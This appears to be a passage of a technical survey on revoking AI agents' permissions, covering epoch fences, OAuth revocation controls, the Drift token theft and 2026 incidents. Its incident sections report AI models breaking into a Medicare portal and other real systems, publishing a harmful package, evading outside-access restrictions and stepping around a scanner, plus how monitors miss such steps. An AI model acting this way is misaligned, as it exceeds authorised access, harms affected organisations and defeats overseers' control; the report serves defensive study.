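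Choi and colleagues also put a limit on how well such a summary can work. If m shortcuts are each equally likely to be present or absent, and a summary keeps b bits of information about them, the chance of a wrong answer about a randomly chosen shortcut is at least

h⁻¹(1 − b/m),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and h⁻¹ gives the value of p between 0 and ½. A summary that keeps half the information will be wrong at least 11% of the time, however clever the model that reads it. The model can do better only by going back to the history or asking the permission system.

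A designer can keep a smaller record by letting each agent receive a given permission from only one source. But this removes the backup that let agent 2 keep working, so a revocation would stop more valid work.

The two offices follow the same pattern as the paired cases described earlier. Models nearly always got those cases right when given the permission system's current decision, and almost never when given only a short extract of past events. In a further test, GPT-5.6 answered both cases correctly in 30 of 32 pairs with the full history and in none with the extract. The extract was identical for both cases in each pair, so no model could have passed using it alone.

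Agents on long jobs usually can't keep the full history in context, so they have to write notes. Choi and colleagues gave two models eight batches of events and let them keep only their own notes between batches.

| Model | Pairs passed with its own notes | Pairs passed with the exact list of grants |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 57 of 96 | 94 of 96 |
| Gemma 4 | 61 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

The exact list always fitted within the space allowed for notes, so lack of room doesn't explain the difference. Some notes kept a delegated grant but lost the one it depended on. In other cases the notes were good enough, but the model still went wrong. In 30 of 32 pairs, Gemma's notes on expiring grants contained what four test questions required, yet Gemma passed only 15 of those 30. The instructions for the two conditions differed slightly and the cases were synthetic, but these results still give the shop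 good reason to keep its record of grants in the permission system and have agents ask it for decisions.

### Closing every path under one grant

Once the system knows which work relies on A, it still has to stop that work at several companies that share no clock or database. Liu and colleagues describe six stages of revocation, which follow a cancellation to a fixed list of gateways. Zhu and Wang deal with work that may be moving between services while the shop withdraws the grant. They call the result *root-scoped quiescence*, in which nothing can take effect on A's old authority but work under B may continue. The root is the grant at the start of a chain of delegations.

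The first step is to close A's current *epoch*, a numbered version of its authority. If A was in epoch 1, the approval system moves it to epoch 2 and stops issuing or extending permissions under epoch 1. In the same transaction, it freezes the list of services to check and messages already in transit. Opening epoch 2 doesn't give anyone new authority, because that requires a new grant.

Each service that can produce an effect then installs a *fence*, a marker at the commit point that makes it refuse work issued under withdrawn authority. The services can't all do this at the same instant. Suppose the epoch closes at 14:30:00 and the payment company installs its fence at 14:30:04. The company refuses an epoch 1 refund that arrives at 14:30:05, but may have accepted one at 14:30:02. The earlier refund needs a signed receipt to show it came before the fence. It is still unauthorised, since the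 grant had ended, but the shop knows about it and can try to recover the money. Only the order of events at the payment company matters, so its clock doesn't have to agree with the shop's.

Messages between services need to be tracked separately. Checks may correctly show that the queue has nothing left to send and the worker has received nothing, while a message in transit between them can still trigger the refund. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message a unique number and require exactly one recorded ending for it: a listed service accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. Comparing totals isn't enough, because if ten messages are sent, message 4 is lost and message 7 arrives twice, the totals still match.

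The system then reaches one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent*: every fence is in place, and every carrier and message that relied on A has stopped, has a receipt or has moved to another valid grant.
- *Not quiescent*: the evidence shows something still active, such as a live timer or a refund accepted after the fence.
- *Indeterminate*: nothing is known to be active, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

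A known problem takes priority over missing evidence, and waiting longer never turns either into a quiescent verdict. A quiescent verdict doesn't mean that the worker is idle or that anyone has reversed earlier payments.

Zhu and Wang wrote a small implementation and registered 17 test cases with their expected outcomes. All 17 came out as expected. Seven of them show what each step contributes when an effect under the old grant is already scheduled.

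| What the controller did | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted |
| Closed the epoch without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Closed the epoch and installed a fence | 2 | Refused |
| Did both, then restarted the system | 1 | Refused |
| Did both, with a process still holding old data | 1 | Refused |

A separately written checker accepted all 17 records and rejected 44 copies that the researchers had deliberately corrupted and given matching hashes. This is good evidence that the program follows its own rules. But the tests involved no live provider, network requests, or real MCP or A2A service, and the effects were entries in a local file.

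The proofs depend on the list of services being complete, and on services reporting honestly and providing fences or other evidence that old work has ended. If the payment company offers no fence, reliable lookup, enforced expiry or final receipt, the verdict stays indeterminate, even if the old refund never goes out.

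## Deployed products and incidents

Many online services let an owner cut off an AI agent with one button or command. Each control cancels only some kinds of credential, so an owner who uses it in an emergency needs to know which kind the agent holds.

### What an owner can revoke

Buildkite, a service that companies use to build and test software, lets an administrator disconnect outside applications across a whole company. Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* describes a button that revokes existing OAuth access and refresh tokens, including those behind the remote MCP connections that AI agents can use. The disconnected applications stop working until their users authorise them again. The button doesn't affect

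- personal API access tokens, which developers can use in their own scripts
- agent tokens, which connect the machines that run the builds (these "agents" aren't AI agents)
- browser sessions
- OAuth tokens issued without a refresh token
- access to other organisations
- authorisations that users make after the administrator confirms.

Suppose a developer at the shop has connected a coding agent to Buildkite and also pasted a personal token into a script that the agent can run. The button ends the connection, but the script still works. The administrator has to find that token on a separate audit page and remove its access to the company's data, as Buildkite's *Managing API access tokens* describes. The last exception on the list is also a risk, because a developer who doesn't know why the agent lost its connection may reconnect it.

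Buildkite runs the revocation in the background and doesn't explain in its announcement how an administrator can tell when it has finished. The administrator can try an old token, but one refusal doesn't show that every server would refuse that token or that Buildkite has revoked the others.

Other companies offer narrower or broader controls. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* and Redpanda's *rpk ai oauth-client revoke-tokens* (2026) describe controls for AI agents' connections. GitHub's *Reviewing and revoking personal access tokens in your organization* and the developer documentation of Webex, a video-meeting service, cover access tokens in general.

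| Control | What it revokes | What can still work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic, one connection | One user's session with an application | The application's registration, so the user can reconnect |
| Elastic, whole application | Every user's connection through it | Other active applications in the same project |
| Redpanda's AI gateway | Every refresh token for one application | Access tokens already issued, typically for minutes |
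| Webex | A refresh token and all its access tokens | The same tokens, for "a short while", in systems that keep a copy of their status |
| GitHub's page for organisation owners | Newer "fine-grained" personal tokens | Older "classic" tokens, until they expire, unless the organisation has restricted them |

Elastic describes its revocation as immediate, while Redpanda and Webex warn of a delay. The warning is more useful to an owner because it suggests how long to keep watching for further actions.

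Finding the right credential is easier if each agent has its own. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, one practitioner recommends a unique key for every agent, and another warns that companies must also remove trust settings between platforms. If Google Cloud accepts an identity issued by Microsoft's Entra, for example, the agent may be able to use both platforms.

Coding agents also keep approvals that don't involve a token. A user can allow a command once or give it standing permission, and in one vulnerability that Santos-Grueiro reviewed, the standing permission covered more than the user had approved. Revoking OAuth access doesn't withdraw permission to run a command on the user's own computer. The user has to do that in the coding agent.

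### Tokens that leak into public code

All these controls require an owner to notice a problem first. Cloudflare, which provides network and security services, has automated the response to one common leak, a token that someone publishes by accident along with their code. Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley, in *Securing non-human identities*, cite a count of more than 28 million passwords, keys and other secrets published this way on GitHub in one year. They describe the process as follows:

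1. Cloudflare gives each new token a recognisable prefix and a checksum, a short code calculated from the rest of the token.
2. GitHub scans every change to the code it hosts for strings in this format and uses the checksum to rule out lookalikes.
3. If the code is public, GitHub notifies Cloudflare, which revokes the token.
4. Cloudflare emails the owner, who can create a new one.

If the code is private, GitHub only notifies the owner, and the token works until the owner revokes it. This is a reasonable compromise, since fewer people can read private code and automatic revocation would interrupt legitimate work that uses the token. But a coding agent with access to the private code can read the token. Cloudflare's older tokens remain valid but are harder for scanners to recognise, so owners have to replace them to get the full benefit of scanning.

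The owner learns from the email that the token was revoked, but not whether a stranger used it first. To find out, the owner has to compare the account's activity with what its own programs were meant to do.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Scanning public code doesn't help when thieves get tokens some other way. Salesloft's sales tool, Drift, could read its customers' records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift refresh tokens to open the Salesforce data of more than 700 organisations, according to an article by the security company Material Security in The Hacker News. The thefts began around 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, about 12 days after the first misuse.

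The customers had approved the connection to Drift, and the tokens were genuine. The thieves didn't need to log in, so a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, couldn't stop them. A check of the grant alone, one of the five kinds of evidence that Santos-Grueiro lists, would have passed, because Drift's permission was still live and the token couldn't show that somebody else was using it.

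Reconciliation would also have been difficult. A grant for one $40 refund is specific enough for a checker to catch a second payment. But permission to read customer records covers a thief's export as well as an ordinary lookup, so a checker that only compares each request with the grant would miss the theft. It would have to detect a change in behaviour, such as an unusually large export. Material Security, which sells this kind of monitoring, recommends it. The company reports that 45% of organisations do nothing to monitor OAuth grants at scale, and that another 33% rely on manual methods such as spreadsheets.

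Revoking Drift's tokens blocked further use of them, but it didn't invalidate other credentials in the data the thieves had exported. The thieves searched that data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data service Snowflake. A record of everything delegated from the original grant wouldn't list these credentials, because nobody had granted them to Drift. Each customer had to search its own data for secrets and replace every one it found.

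### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

The Drift thieves were people using software's permissions, but in June 2026 an AI agent got into a government system by itself. OpenAI was training and testing an internal model on research questions, including one about public spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones, according to a company statement relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its models accessed Australian government websites "in ways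 they were not authorised to".

Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages later released in the Australian parliament. The Australian Computer Society (ACS), a professional body, sets out these dates in Australian time in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
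| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The minister's staff inform the prime minister's office | 92 |
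| 24 September | The government makes the breach public | 97 |

OpenAI found the access in its own records while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It was doing the review because other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Services Australia had noticed nothing and that the government is investigating why. After the email arrived, the agency's staff went through their own logs to check whether the model had done only what OpenAI described. This was the right comparison because the logs didn't depend on OpenAI, but the staff made it almost three months late, and only because OpenAI had told them about the access.

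The first description was also incomplete. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. A briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. OpenAI later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might not have changed passwords and keys that the model had read.

The agent had no permission that anyone could revoke. According to OpenAI's email, the model hadn't used a private account or a password. Services Australia could stop it only by closing the portal, which also cut off everyone who used it for public statistics. Almost all of the 88 days before the closure had passed by the time the agency read the email. The agency then took four more days to close the portal, partly because its staff first saw the email on a Friday afternoon and began testing the reported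 flaw on the Monday.

OpenAI's agents had also visited three other Australian sites, where it was harder to decide which actions were unauthorised. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to bypass access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. At Victoria's health department, they used an access key they had found. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible, because that depends on the department's policies. Even if the log shows exactly what the agents retrieved, only the department can settle whether those policies allowed it. The site of a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales returned settings and system logs along with public figures.

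OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He described a review of agent tests going back to November 2025, so OpenAI may yet find earlier cases (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The company has also added real-time monitoring that raises an alarm when a model in training makes unauthorised contact with the internet. It reported a later case to the New South Wales government within 48 hours (The News International, *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*). That is much faster than the month it took in the Medicare case, although the two cases may have required different amounts of investigation.

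### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

The Hugging Face break-in also led Anthropic to check its own records. The company tests its models' hacking ability with exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models got into the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. The instructions stated that the test machines had no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup.

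| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest incidents take place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review, finds suspicious runs and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | It has identified all three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and contacts the three organisations |
| 30 July | It publishes its account |

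Anthropic found the incidents one day after it started looking and took three more days to notify the organisations. The earliest incidents had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days. Anthropic had the transcripts the whole time, and it acknowledges that reviewing them more closely or monitoring in real time could have exposed the problem sooner. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't detected anything either.

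The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Sampling works well for estimating the rate of common errors, but a company has to search all the records to find a handful of serious cases. The review may have missed other such runs. Anthropic was also reviewing its own conduct, and on 30 July it was still arranging an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models.

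Anthropic stopped the evaluations before it knew whether any of the suspicious runs had caused harm. This delayed testing, but if the evaluations had continued, another run could have reached another company. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, also mentions a temporary halt in training, but an AI system wrote that summary. In the most serious incident, the models had already extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Stopping the tests didn't invalidate those credentials, and as in the Drift case, only the affected organisation could replace them.

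In another incident, a model published a harmful software package, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The public registry removed the package automatically. If the run was one of the earliest, this happened months before anyone at Anthropic knew of it. A service that receives an agent's work can therefore sometimes limit the damage even when the agent's operator isn't watching.

The models' instructions were in effect a badly written grant, because they told the models to break in and find the text but set no limits on where to look. A grant that named the permitted machines would have let both the models and a gateway check whether a target was allowed. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions would probably have prevented the incidents, but a gateway that blocked every other address would have worked whatever the models believed.

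The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but it had already broken in. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the model that stopped was the newest. But these were different exercises with one to four runs each, so they provide little evidence about whether newer models in general are safer.

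### Withdrawing a model's access and restoring it

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes a case in which the company withdrew a model's access and later restored it. The model was designed to work by itself for very long periods, and employees had limited access to it. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

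In one test, the model was told to improve a method for training a small language model and to post the results only on the company's internal Slack. The public benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and after an hour it had got past the restrictions on outside access and published its work. It had treated a document it was reading as permission to act, the mistake Zhou and Zhang warn about.

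OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited the method, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, it continued through steps that could each look acceptable. A gateway that checks one call at a time is poorly suited to catching this, just as it can't detect that two permitted purchases together exceed a limit.

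OpenAI suspended internal use of the model after incidents like these. It then made four changes before restoring access:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, which earlier versions had done poorly.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it and alert the user.
- It let users inspect long sessions and the monitor's interventions more easily.

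OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier tasks in which the suspended model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access under continued monitoring. OpenAI couldn't wait for a series of successes, as TRAP does before it raises an agent's permission level, because a suspended model can't build up a record of good behaviour.

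This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards help, but OpenAI gives no counts, and the tasks came from failures its developers already knew of. The replays also varied at random, so the model didn't always attempt the same action. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. It did no harm because it timed out. In another, the model tried to access colleagues' machines without a good reason, but failed.

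The monitor also relies on users, who decide whether to continue when it pauses a task, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted for them to review. OpenAI is adjusting the monitor to interrupt less often, which should help users take each alert seriously, as long as the monitor doesn't miss more real problems.

By 20 July, several weeks after the model's return, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It hadn't yet discovered the Medicare access, which happened during training and evaluation, not in employees' everyday use. A company that restores one kind of access under stricter monitoring still has to check whether its other agents have the same monitoring.

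### Legal duties

Australian law did not require OpenAI or Anthropic to notify anyone when they found these incidents. The government has since accepted a recommendation to make AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their systems, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It also plans to create a regulator that can impose penalties, and to introduce the legislation in 2027. Both companies told parliament they would welcome a reporting requirement.

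The European Union's AI Act will require AI systems that it classes as high-risk to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply and use these systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Suppliers will also have to design the systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

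A support agent that only issues refunds would probably fall outside the high-risk class. Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't require logs to link each effect to the permission grant that covered it, or companies to prove that a revocation has reached every service.
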